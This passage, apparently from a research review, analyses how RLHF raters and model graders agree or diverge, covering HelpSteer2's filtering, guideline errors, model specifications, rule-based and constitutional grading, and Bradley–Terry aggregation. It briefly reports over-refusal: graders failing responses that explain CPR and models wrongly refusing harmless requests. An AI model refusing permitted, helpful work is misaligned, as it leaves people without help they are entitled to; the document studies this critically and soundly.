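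The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called it a tie and the other picked a winner. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether a difference existed or mattered. Trained raters may notice errors that others miss, or they may have learned to ignore differences that others care about.

The groups also differed in education and employment, so the whole difference should not be attributed to training. A mathematics graduate would probably judge a proof differently from most people even without instruction in rating. Yan's team does not report how often members of the same group agreed with each other, so the comparison cannot show whether training reduced disagreement.

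The researchers also used GPT-4 as a grader. It agreed with the trained staff on 64% of pairs and with the public on 44%. These figures come from a different sample of 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two human groups had disagreed on them. In the body of the paper, the researchers compare the 64% with the 70% from the full set and conclude that AI raters match experts less well than human raters do. This comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the public would have matched the staff far less than 70% of the time on pairs picked for disagreement. GPT-4's closer match with the staff is also weak evidence that the staff were right, since both could have made the same mistakes.

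### How agreement rose in HelpSteer2

About 1,000 people in the United States, recruited through Scale AI, rated responses for HelpSteer2. At least three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
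|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements behind the second row combined clearer instructions and review with filtering of the ratings. The team worked with Scale AI to clarify edge cases, such as how to score helpfulness when a request is unclear and whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. At least two people reviewed each annotation. The team also kept only the three ratings closest to each other, and Scale AI removed the work of raters it no longer trusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Clarification and review could have changed how people judged, but the other steps only affected which ratings were counted. The paper does not report these effects separately, so readers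 can't tell how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from clearer guidelines.

In the last step, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Kappa rose to 0.791 only because these samples were removed. Over the whole project, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

Keeping only the closest ratings can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. Suppose five people choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three of them will choose the same letter, so a developer who keeps the three closest choices will always have unanimous ratings. A five-point scale weakens this effect but does not remove it.

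Discarding ratings after they are collected can raise measured agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five raters per pair said which response was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. Kappa for the raw ratings was 0.489. After the raters had finished, the team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, where the average rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878.

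Filtering may still be sensible, because an outlying rating is often careless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect individual preferences, which is partly why they tolerated a gap of two points. But the kappa of 0.79 covers only the ratings they kept, so it doesn't measure how much the raters agreed overall. A later study of HelpSteer2's individual ratings found strong disagreement on 24% of pairs.

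The agreement figures for coherence are low for a different reason. The average coherence score in the final data was 3.64 out of 4, so raters mostly chose between the top two scores, and chance agreement was high.

Averages can also hide disagreement about what deserves a reward. In the finished dataset, helpfulness scores correlated strongly with correctness (0.94) and hardly at all with verbosity (0.06). Wang's team takes the low correlation with verbosity as a sign that raters were not rewarding length. But if some raters liked long responses and others disliked them, their preferences would cancel out in the average, and the correlation would also be near zero. The later study of individual ratings found that length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2, which makes this explanation plausible.

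### Why agreement cannot reveal a mistake in the guidelines

Even if clearer instructions had produced all of HelpSteer2's gain, the figures would show only that raters had become more alike. Write r for the reward function that the developer wants raters to apply. The function that rater i applies at work is then

r_i = r + g + d_i

Here g is an error in the guidelines, or in gold labels based on them, and d_i is the rater's own deviation. All three depend on the response. The difference between two raters is

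r_i − r_j = d_i − d_j

The error g has cancelled out. Good training brings every d_i closer to zero and the raters closer to each other, but they converge on r + g.

The next table shows one pair of responses for which the developer would want A to lead by one point. In the second row, half the raters add two points to A's lead and half subtract two. In the third row, the raters have no deviations of their own, but a mistake in the guidelines reduces A's lead by two points.

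| Situation | Raters' gap between A and B | Share choosing A | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1 for everyone | 73% | 61% |
| Raters deviate, guidelines correct | +3 for half, −1 for half | 61% | 52% |
| Raters comply, guidelines wrong | −1 for everyone | 27% | 61% |

Someone who looked only at agreement would prefer the third situation to the second, even though the third leads the reward model to favour the wrong response. Agreement in the third is also the same as it would be if nothing had gone wrong.

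InstructGPT is a mild example, because its raters followed one order of priorities when producing training data and another in the final evaluation. If the later instructions reflect what the developer wanted, g was not zero during training. Raters who followed the earlier instructions perfectly would have agreed with each other and still favoured some responses that the developer later wanted ranked lower. An omission can have the same effect, as when the 2019 summarization instructions did not mention copying.

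*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a faulty rule. It used language models to grade whether responses complied with statements in OpenAI's Model Spec. One statement said the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. The graders marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed's team blames both the statement's wording and the graders' narrow reading of it. Human raters who applied the wording just as strictly would have agreed closely with one another despite the faulty rule.

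Testing raters on gold labels can even make things worse if the people who wrote the labels relied on the same faulty guidelines. A rater whose own deviation cancels the guidelines' error (d_i = −g) judges exactly as the developer wants, but will do badly on the gold labels and may lose the job.

To find g, a developer needs information from outside the guidelines. Researchers can judge a sample of responses on their merits before looking up what the rules require, then investigate any differences. They can also ask raters how often they agreed with a rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. Low agreement may mean only that raters have different values, but the developer can use it to decide which rules to check. Publishing the guidelines also helps because, as Röttger and colleagues observe, people can challenge a belief once it is written down.

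### Raters and model specifications

The guidelines for many rating jobs could all draw on one model specification. OpenAI named the AI trainers who work on RLHF among the intended readers of its first Model Spec, but that doesn't show how much of the document a rater reads for a given job or whether the job's guidelines match it.

Developers also use such texts in ways that don't require human raters. Ahmed and colleagues describe how Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. A specification used this way shapes the model directly or through model graders, which also disagree with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three graders applying OpenAI's specification had a kappa of only 0.42.

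No published study appears to have compared human raters working with a model specification to similar raters working without one. In two studies that come close, every rater had the written text. Ahmed's team had three people judge whether each response complied with a statement from OpenAI's specification. Kappa was low, which the team attributes to most responses being compliant. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), three experts checked 1,200 responses, each against about 20 written specifications. Their judgements matched a model grader's with a kappa of 0.86, but the researchers divided the responses among the experts, so this figure does not measure agreement between people.

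The three-group experiment on hate speech would be a good template for the missing test. Researchers could have raters judge the same pairs of responses, after randomly assigning them to receive no guidance, a short summary, the relevant passages of a specification or the whole document. They would have to keep everyone's ratings, including those of people who disagreed, so that any rise in agreement could not come from dropping raters. Repeating some pairs would show how often raters agree with themselves. The people who wrote the specification could judge the same pairs independently, to check whether raters who agreed had also understood the text as intended.

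Longer guidelines might not make raters agree more. Ahmed's team divided OpenAI's specification into 46 statements for testing, and a rater who has to find the right one for every response may tire, as people learning the harder rule in the grid game seem to have done. Raters shown only the relevant passages could therefore agree more than those given the whole document, although someone would first have to decide which passages are relevant.

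## How far a model specification settles what the right rating is

A developer who fears that raters will tire of a long specification, or interpret it differently, can use a model grader instead. People would write the rules once and debate them openly, and a single model would apply them to every response. On this view, the right rating is the one the rules require, and a rater's own taste doesn't count. Because the model is the only grader, there are no other ratings to conflict with its own.

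The proposal has advantages. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had language models classify conditions taken from laws and company rules. When he repeated the task months later, three of the models reproduced 97% to 99% of their labels. The ten people who judged answers to their own ChatGPT questions twice made the same choice only 68% of the time, though their task was much more open. With model graders, a developer can also correct a rule easily by editing the text and grading everything again. Finally, a written rule supplies the reason for a choice directly, whereas a reward model fitted to people's choices has to infer the reason and may settle on an accidental one, such as length, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything*.

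Relying on one judge also carries a risk. A rater's judgements combine what the developer wants (r), any error in the guidelines (g) and the rater's own deviation (d_i). Averaging over many raters cancels some of these deviations. A single grader has one deviation, d, and nothing cancels it:

learned reward ≈ r + g + d

The proposal therefore needs a text that would lead any competent reader to the same verdict. Researchers can test this by giving several graders the same text and comparing their verdicts.

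### How a text becomes a training signal

Early versions of the idea still relied on people. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent with 23 rules, including bans on threats and on claiming to have a body. Raters considered one rule at a time and judged whether a conversation broke it. The researchers trained a model to predict these judgements from the rule and the conversation, and used its predictions in reinforcement learning alongside a reward learned from ordinary preferences. Raters who judged a single rule did not have to weigh one fault against another, but they could still disagree about whether a remark was a threat.

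In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model make the judgements about harm. In the first stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own response using a written principle, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. In the second stage, a model chooses which of two responses better fits a principle. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

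Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that the model uses one principle from the list for each comparison and does not weigh them all together. Suppose ten principles bear on a pair of responses, with seven favouring response A and three favouring response B. If each principle is used equally often, the labels split seven to three, and the preference model learns a gap of 0.85 points, just as it would from ten raters who split the same way. The conflict is now between principles instead of raters, and the outcome depends on how many principles favour each response, regardless of how much each principle matters.

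Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took a more mechanical approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke the rules down into yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as "contains profanity" or "discusses illegal activities". A model grader estimates the probability p that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum goes into the reward:

total reward = r(response) + w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + …

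The researchers chose the weights to reproduce an explicit ranking of kinds of response. Suppose the model should refuse a request, and the weights are +2 for declining, +1 for a brief apology and −2 for a lecture. A refusal with an apology scores 3, and adding a lecture lowers the score to 1. If two graders disagree about whether a sentence amounts to a lecture, the developer can see where they differ and how much that changes the score.

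In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, also at OpenAI, taught the safety rules to the model that answers users. The model learns to reason through the rules before it responds, first from examples of such reasoning and then through reinforcement learning, where a grader with access to the rules supplies the reward. The grader interprets the rules during training and the model interprets them afterwards, and their interpretations may differ.

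RewardAnything comes closest to the ideal of changing only the text. Its grader, a model with 8 billion parameters, takes a principle in plain language, a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. To train it, Yu and colleagues had four larger language models rank responses under 150 principles and kept the parts of each ranking that most of the four supported. Training rewarded the grader for matching these rankings and scores, and penalized it more for reversing a clear difference than a slight one.

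It ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on 50 new principles, close to the 82.5% of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But GPT-4.1 was one of the four models used to make the answer key, so these figures partly measure how well models agree. Two people checked each ranking in the key, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The two agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. They were reviewing an existing ranking, which is easier than producing one and may have made them more likely to accept it.

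In a trial, Yu and colleagues trained a language model using only this grader's scores under a single principle as the reward. The principle put safety first, warned against refusing harmless requests, and then gave equal weight to warmth, appropriate humour and helpfulness. The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and when it rightly refused a request, it more often offered the user an alternative. A short text can therefore steer training, but because the trial used only one grader, it can't establish whether another would have read the principle the same way.

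### Three graders with the same specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by a team that included Anthropic researchers, is the most direct evidence on whether graders converge. The team drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. The team also produced versions in which the user leans towards one of the values, since a neutral request is easier to answer without taking sides. After removing failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios.

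Twelve models from four companies responded. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each response to a point on this range. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. A deviation of 1.5 or more counted as high, which means at least two models were three or more points apart.

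The team then tested responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the full spec and judged each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the majority verdict on 1,000 scenarios of each kind, counting "ambiguous" as a failure.

| Scenarios | All five responses pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
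|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

The researchers treat the last column as a sign of faults in the specification. If five models respond very differently, at least one should have found an acceptable answer, unless the text rules them all out. This is a reasonable way to find suspect passages, but each model could also have made a different mistake.

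The graders often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more judges, was 0.42, slightly below the agreement between two researchers judging Reddit summaries. The next table gives the agreement for each pair of graders. Its last two columns can be calculated from the flag rates and the agreement rates.

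| Pair of graders | Agree | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Claude was stricter overall than the other two graders, but this explains only part of the disagreement. The other two were almost equally strict and still disagreed on 23% of responses. Each was the stricter one in about half of those cases, so making one of them more lenient would not have resolved their disagreement.

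In one disputed case, a parent who plans to homeschool asked for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The model wrote a detailed outline without the two topics and mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. o3 passed the response because the request was permissible, the outline contained no falsehoods, and the remark about education gently pointed out the drawback. Claude 4 Sonnet failed the response because the specification calls for factual accuracy and evidence-based information, and the outline deliberately omitted two well-established theories.

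Both graders had noticed the relevant passage. They disagreed about whether an account can be accurate if it is correct but deliberately incomplete, and the specification did not settle this. OpenAI could add a sentence about omissions that users ask for, but people who disagree about a parent's authority over a child's education would probably also disagree about what that sentence should require.

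All the graders were models, so this is only indirect evidence about human raters. A person might apply common sense where a model follows the wording, or might skim a document that a model processes in full. The researchers believe that people would also find these interpretations subjective, but did not test this. OpenAI has since revised the specification, and newer graders may agree more often. Agreement is also probably higher on everyday requests, because the 5,000 responses seem to have come mainly from contentious scenarios. Their flag rates were 36% to 48%, while in the random sample the majority flagged at least one response in only 24% of scenarios.

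Using a single grader would hide these disputes without resolving them, and a single grader can also contradict itself. Rhodes added neutral wording around the conditions his models had disagreed about, without changing their meaning. Claude Opus then changed its label for 33% of them, compared with 5% for clear cases, and GPT-4o did so for 44%, compared with 7%. The repeat rates of 97% to 99% applied only when the wording and the model both stayed the same. When Anthropic replaced the version of Claude Sonnet that Rhodes had used, the new version's labels did not match the old ones. A developer who upgrades its grader may therefore change how its rules are applied, even if their text stays the same.

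### Contradictions, vague terms and gaps

The disputes in the stress test arise from several kinds of fault, and each needs a different repair. Some passages conflict. For example, OpenAI's specification requires the model both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid causing harm. If a user asks for information that could serve either research or an attack, and the specification does not list it as restricted, refusing breaks the first rule and answering may break the second. The developer has to say which rule takes priority, because a more careful reading cannot resolve the conflict.

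A rule can also conflict with an exception. One user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis for friends on social media, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal because the specification compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude failed it because the specification lets users have their own material transformed, even if it is sensitive.

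Other passages use terms that need a definition. In one scenario, a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One response emphasised fairness and the other the market, and the graders faulted both for not taking an objective point of view. The specification doesn't define an objective answer to such a question, and there may not be one. In a simpler case, a model explained how banks assess loans, using a made-up example. o3 classified this as financial advice without the required disclaimer, while Claude classified it as education. A definition of financial advice could settle that dispute.

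The text also has gaps, where it permits several responses without ranking them. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The graders passed all five responses, although most people would probably find the ones with suggestions more useful.

Gaps matter for RLHF because a reward model learns from differences between responses. A grader that only passes or fails responses provides no basis for ranking the five when all pass or all fail. That happened in 77% of the randomly chosen scenarios. Many of those responses may have been nearly the same, but it also happened in 23% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. To rank such responses, the developer needs a further judgement from a rater or grader, which will reflect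 the preferences of whoever or whatever makes it as well as the rules.

### People and model graders side by side

Ahmed and colleagues directly compared human raters with model graders. They audited 16 models against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Google's were those written for Sparrow), using 20 test prompts for each rule. Their main measure was whether a company's model follows that company's rules, according to its own grader. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

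The scores depended somewhat on the grader. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient of the three graders and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and their scores differed by more than nine percentage points for some combinations of model and rules. Each also scored its own responses slightly higher under its own company's rules. A developer that uses its own model as the only grader would build any such bias into the reward.

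Three paid raters judged whether 60 responses complied with statements from OpenAI's specification. The table gives each rater's average kappa with the other two raters and with the three model graders.

| Rater | With the other raters | With the model graders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people agree with the graders at least as well as with each other. That would make sense if the graders made fewer careless mistakes than the raters. But with only 60 responses, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The large share of compliant responses, which raises chance agreement, could explain the first two raters' low figures. The third rater agreed with anyone else no more often than chance would produce, so the written statements had not given all three people the same standard.

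### What the rules leave to whoever applies them

Even a specification without mistakes leaves decisions to its reader. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and distinguish three situations. If the principles that bear on a pair of responses all favour the same one (consensus), the reader has nothing to decide. The reader does have to decide if the principles favour different responses (conflict) or if none of them is decisive (indifference).

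In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. One response tells the user to see a doctor at once and lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes. Another also recommends a doctor but promises that the user will soon feel better. A reader who puts accuracy first will probably choose the first response, and one who puts reducing anxiety first will choose the second, even though both accept all three principles and apply them competently.

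Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets of human judgements about safety, one of them from Anthropic's project on helpful and harmless assistants. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports that they found the relevant principles either conflicted or favoured neither response in a large portion of the data. Raters also sometimes rejected the response that every relevant principle favoured. Buyl and colleagues describe this as an arbitrary use of discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* describes it as misreading or ignoring the text.

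Both descriptions are too harsh on the raters in the Anthropic data, who had no list of principles to follow and mostly decided for themselves what "harmless" meant. Their choices may show that the principles leave out something the raters cared about. Somebody also has to decide which response each principle favours, and a mistake at that step would make a sensible rater look arbitrary. The finding that principles often conflict is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that a list of principles without priorities will often not settle which label is right.

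Replacing human raters with models does not remove this discretion. Buyl and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's choices can closely reproduce how those people prioritised principles, but a language model trained with RLHF may not. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers did not train on these datasets, prioritised principles substantially differently from the raters.

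Judges face a similar problem when they apply general principles to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. Buyl and colleagues borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which somebody must weigh against each other. Courts build up precedents gradually, and other courts can review and correct them. But a preference label comes without reasons, and a trained model can repeat the same choice in millions of conversations before anyone reviews it. Buyl and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how raters and graders prioritise principles and to publish the results.

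### Which kind of text narrows disagreement

Graders most easily apply rules about things they can see in a response. Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to evaluate a statement in OpenAI's specification that asked for most refusals to be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. When a user asked for a fake recruiter's message to trick someone into entering personal details, all three graders passed GPT-4.1's one-line refusal and failed the long ones from Claude and Gemini. Graders also reached unanimous verdicts under the faulty statement on preventing imminent harm, under which they failed responses for explaining CPR.

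Most qualities developers care about are harder to observe than length, so a specification also needs rules for weighing them. Yu and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses where the correct one was short and the wrong one was long and well formatted, changing only the principle they gave their grader.

| Principle | Correct response chosen |
|---|---|
| Length only | 20.5% |
| Length first, then correctness | 25.8% |
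| Length and correctness equally | 60.7% |
| Correctness first, then length | 81.6% |
| Correctness only | 82.5% |
| "Good responses are preferred" | 75.0% |
| "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" | 65.8% |
| Correctness, then detail, then format, with a rule for conflicts | 77.9% |

The grader followed the principle it was given even when that principle was perverse. When told to consider only length, it picked the wrong response about four times in five. Naming accuracy and detail as goals without ranking them worked worse than the vaguest principle, because the two goals favour opposite responses in these pairs. Ranking them raised the share of correct choices from 65.8% to 77.9%. That was only three points above the vaguest principle, probably because the grader already tended to put correctness first.

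The experiment measured whether one grader chose the correct response, not whether several graders agreed. But ranking the values removes an obvious source of disagreement, since two graders told only to value both accuracy and detail could each follow the instructions and choose different responses.

Rhodes tested more directly whether different readers agree more when a text is longer. Four language models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) classified each condition in a set of rules as one that a fixed check could settle or one that needed judgement. For example, code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is adequate. Like raters, the models had to apply a written definition to borderline cases, though they were not rating responses.

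Rhodes compared three versions of the instructions. The second reworded the original definition as a procedure without adding anything. The third added a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The table shows how often the four models did not all agree.

| Source of the conditions | Original | Reworded | With procedure, boundary rules and examples |
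|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 59% | 34% |
| Guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator | 52% | 55% | 32% |
| Rules for an AI agent that handles credit | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Conditions written for the test | 23% | 23% | 11% |

Rewording had no consistent effect, although individual models changed between 7% and 16% of their labels. The longer instructions cut the share of contested cases by 30.9 percentage points on the EU AI Act and 19.6 on the FINRA guidance. On the credit agent's rules they made no difference overall, because 12 conditions became unanimous and 12 others became contested. Since Rhodes added the procedure, boundary rules and examples together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

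The new agreement was often wrong. On the two regulatory texts, the models went from split to unanimous on 71 conditions, and they were right about 57.7% of them. Where they had already agreed without the longer text, they were right 88.8% of the time. The 71 conditions were harder, and the longer text did help, since the majority verdict on them had previously been right only 49.3% of the time. But a model that always answered "a fixed check is enough" would have scored 74.6%. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models agreed that a condition needed judgement when it did not, so they had reached agreement mainly by becoming more cautious. These accuracy figures are provisional because another language model supplied the reference answers.

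Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones and left the rest of the text unchanged. Accuracy on the newly settled conditions rose to 75.9%. Only 63% of the conditions settled by either version were settled by both. Examples seem to have most influence on cases that a reader considers similar, and readers may disagree about which cases are similar. In the stress test, for instance, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers considered this inconsistent with an example in the specification, in which the assistant helps a tobacco company with a business plan without moralising. Someone who thinks that false medical claims differ from a legal but harmful business would not apply that example here.

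Psychiatrists also responded to poor agreement on diagnoses by writing explicit criteria and structured interviews, as Rhodes recounts. Field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, still found kappas between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three. Clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, so some of the disagreement may have come from changes in what the patient told them. Critics of the manual argue that criteria can make clinicians more consistent without making their diagnoses more accurate.

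A developer can use Rhodes's last test to improve a specification before relying on it. The people responsible for a rule would write two sets of examples they consider equally sound, and graders or raters would judge the same responses with each set. If the verdict on a response changes with the examples, the rule has not settled that case, and the people responsible for it can decide what they meant.

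## What the remaining disagreement does to the learned reward

Raters still disagree on some cases even with careful guidelines, so the reward model's single score for each response has to be a compromise. Researchers can use the Bradley–Terry formula to work out in advance what compromise training will reach.

### The score follows the average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the rating or which criterion that person applied. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fit to such data ranks responses by their average win rate, known as the Borda count. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that there are enough ratings to measure each win rate exactly, and that the reward model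 can give any response any score.

The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score no longer improves the fit. Setting the derivative of the training penalty with respect to A's score to zero gives

sum of A's fitted win rates against the other responses = sum of A's actual win rates against them

If A actually wins more often than B on average, the fit must give A the higher score. If A's score were no higher than B's, then under the formula A would do no better than B against any third response and would win at most half the time against B. A's fitted win rates would then add up to no more than B's, and by the equation above the same would hold for their actual win rates. This contradicts the assumption that A wins more often.

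Suppose raters who never make mistakes rank three responses, X, Y and Z. Sixty percent rank them X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In the fitted model, Y scores 0.31 points higher than X, and X scores 1.24 points higher than Z. The formula therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, but only 40% do. If the developer deletes Z from the data, X scores 0.41 points higher than Y.

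Someone looking for a compromise might reasonably choose Y, because no rater ranks it last, whereas 40% rank X last. It is harder to defend making the choice between X and Y depend on Z, which every rater considers worse than Y. Even if the language model never wrote anything like Z again, the developer would be training it on a ranking that depended on Z.

The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compare X with Y twice as often as they compare either one with Z, X and Y get the same score. If they compare X with Y more often than that, X gets the higher score. So a developer who decides which responses to put side by side also decides, probably without knowing it, which group of raters the model will follow.

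Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want X claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, so X would rank first with 60%.

Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Raters usually see only a few responses to each prompt, and one network scores the responses to all prompts, so its scores for one prompt also depend on what it learned from others. The theorem is a good guide to the direction pooling pushes the scores, but not to the exact ranking of particular responses.

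### Strength of preference

Suppose 60% of raters favour X by 1 point and 40% favour Y by 5 points. On average, Y is better by 1.4 points (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1). If the raters made no errors, X would still win 60% of comparisons and get the higher score.

Raters who choose with Bradley–Terry noise produce the opposite result. Those with a one-point preference for X pick it only 73% of the time, while those with a five-point preference for Y almost always pick Y:

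P(X preferred to Y) = 0.60 × 0.731 + 0.40 × 0.007 = 0.44

Y now gets the higher score, by 0.24 points. The raters who care little are inconsistent, and the developer can infer from this how little they care. Random slips do not provide this information, because they reverse strong and weak preferences equally often.

The effect disappears when preferences are strong compared with the noise. In the next table, the 40% always care five times as much as the 60%, and only the overall strength of the preferences varies.

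| 60% favour X by | 40% favour Y by | Average favours Y by | Choices of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 points | 1.4 points | 44% |
| 2 points | 10 points | 2.8 points | 53% |
| 5 points | 25 points | 7.0 points | 60% |

A developer who trains raters to choose more consistently moves down this table. The raters' choices become better evidence of which response each rater prefers, but worse evidence of how strongly they prefer it. This loss matters little if the raters are applying the developer's rules. If they are supposed to represent people with different needs, the learned reward may serve those people worse.

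In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company uses its customers' ratings to train a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most students but seriously harms those who can't afford college without aid.

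They also prove that comparisons alone cannot always reveal which response has the highest average value, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that raters choose without error. When such choices determine a response's score, each rater contributes only the share of responses they like less than it. A response that a rater loves therefore counts for little more than one that narrowly tops the same rater's list. This isn't always a fault, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as the researchers note.

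Disagreement does less damage if it doesn't depend on which response raters are judging. Each rater's score for a response is the average score for that response plus a personal deviation. If these deviations are independent and equally spread out for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average score under mild conditions. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide raters more than others.

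Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They numbered the possible responses from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above that point, half the population valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value still equalled its number. Response 0.9 is therefore better on average than response 0.7. But response 0.7 wins 80% of its comparisons and response 0.9 only 50%, because half the population puts response 0.9 at the bottom. The learned scores closely followed the win rates rather than the average values. Ordinary preference training on these data would steer a model towards responses that nobody minds, even when divisive ones are better on average.

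### What an even split can hide

A 50:50 split gives a reward gap of zero, and very different groups of raters can produce it.

| Raters | Choices of A over B | Learned gap | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Half favour A by 5 points, half favour B by 5 points | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% favour A by 5 points, 80% favour B by 0.5 points | 50% | 0 | A leads by 0.6 |

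When the learned reward scores responses A and B equally, reinforcement learning leaves them in the same proportions as in the starting model. This is harmless if everyone is indifferent between them, but if people are split into two opposed camps, users will often get the response they would have strongly rejected.

A third response, C, might suit both camps as a compromise. Suppose each camp values its favourite at 5 points, the other camp's favourite at 0 and C at 4. C's average is then 4 points, against 2.5 for A and for B. With Bradley–Terry noise in the raters' choices, C beats either of them about 63% of the time, so the reward model would give C the highest score. If raters made no errors, C would win only half its comparisons with A and half with B, and all three would get the same score.

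The last row of the table illustrates a general limit on preference training. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could achieve to the average value of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average value that was possible.

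Suppose there are many responses besides A. The 80% value each of them at 0.5 points and A at 0, while the 20% value A at 5 points and the others at 0. Every pair then splits about 50:50. With only one comparison from each rater, no method can do better than guess which response is A, even though A's average value is 1.0 and every other response's is 0.4.

Gölz and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let s be the largest gap in score that any rater can have between two responses, with the lowest possible score set at zero. With one comparison per rater and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

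(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s))/(1 − exp(−s))

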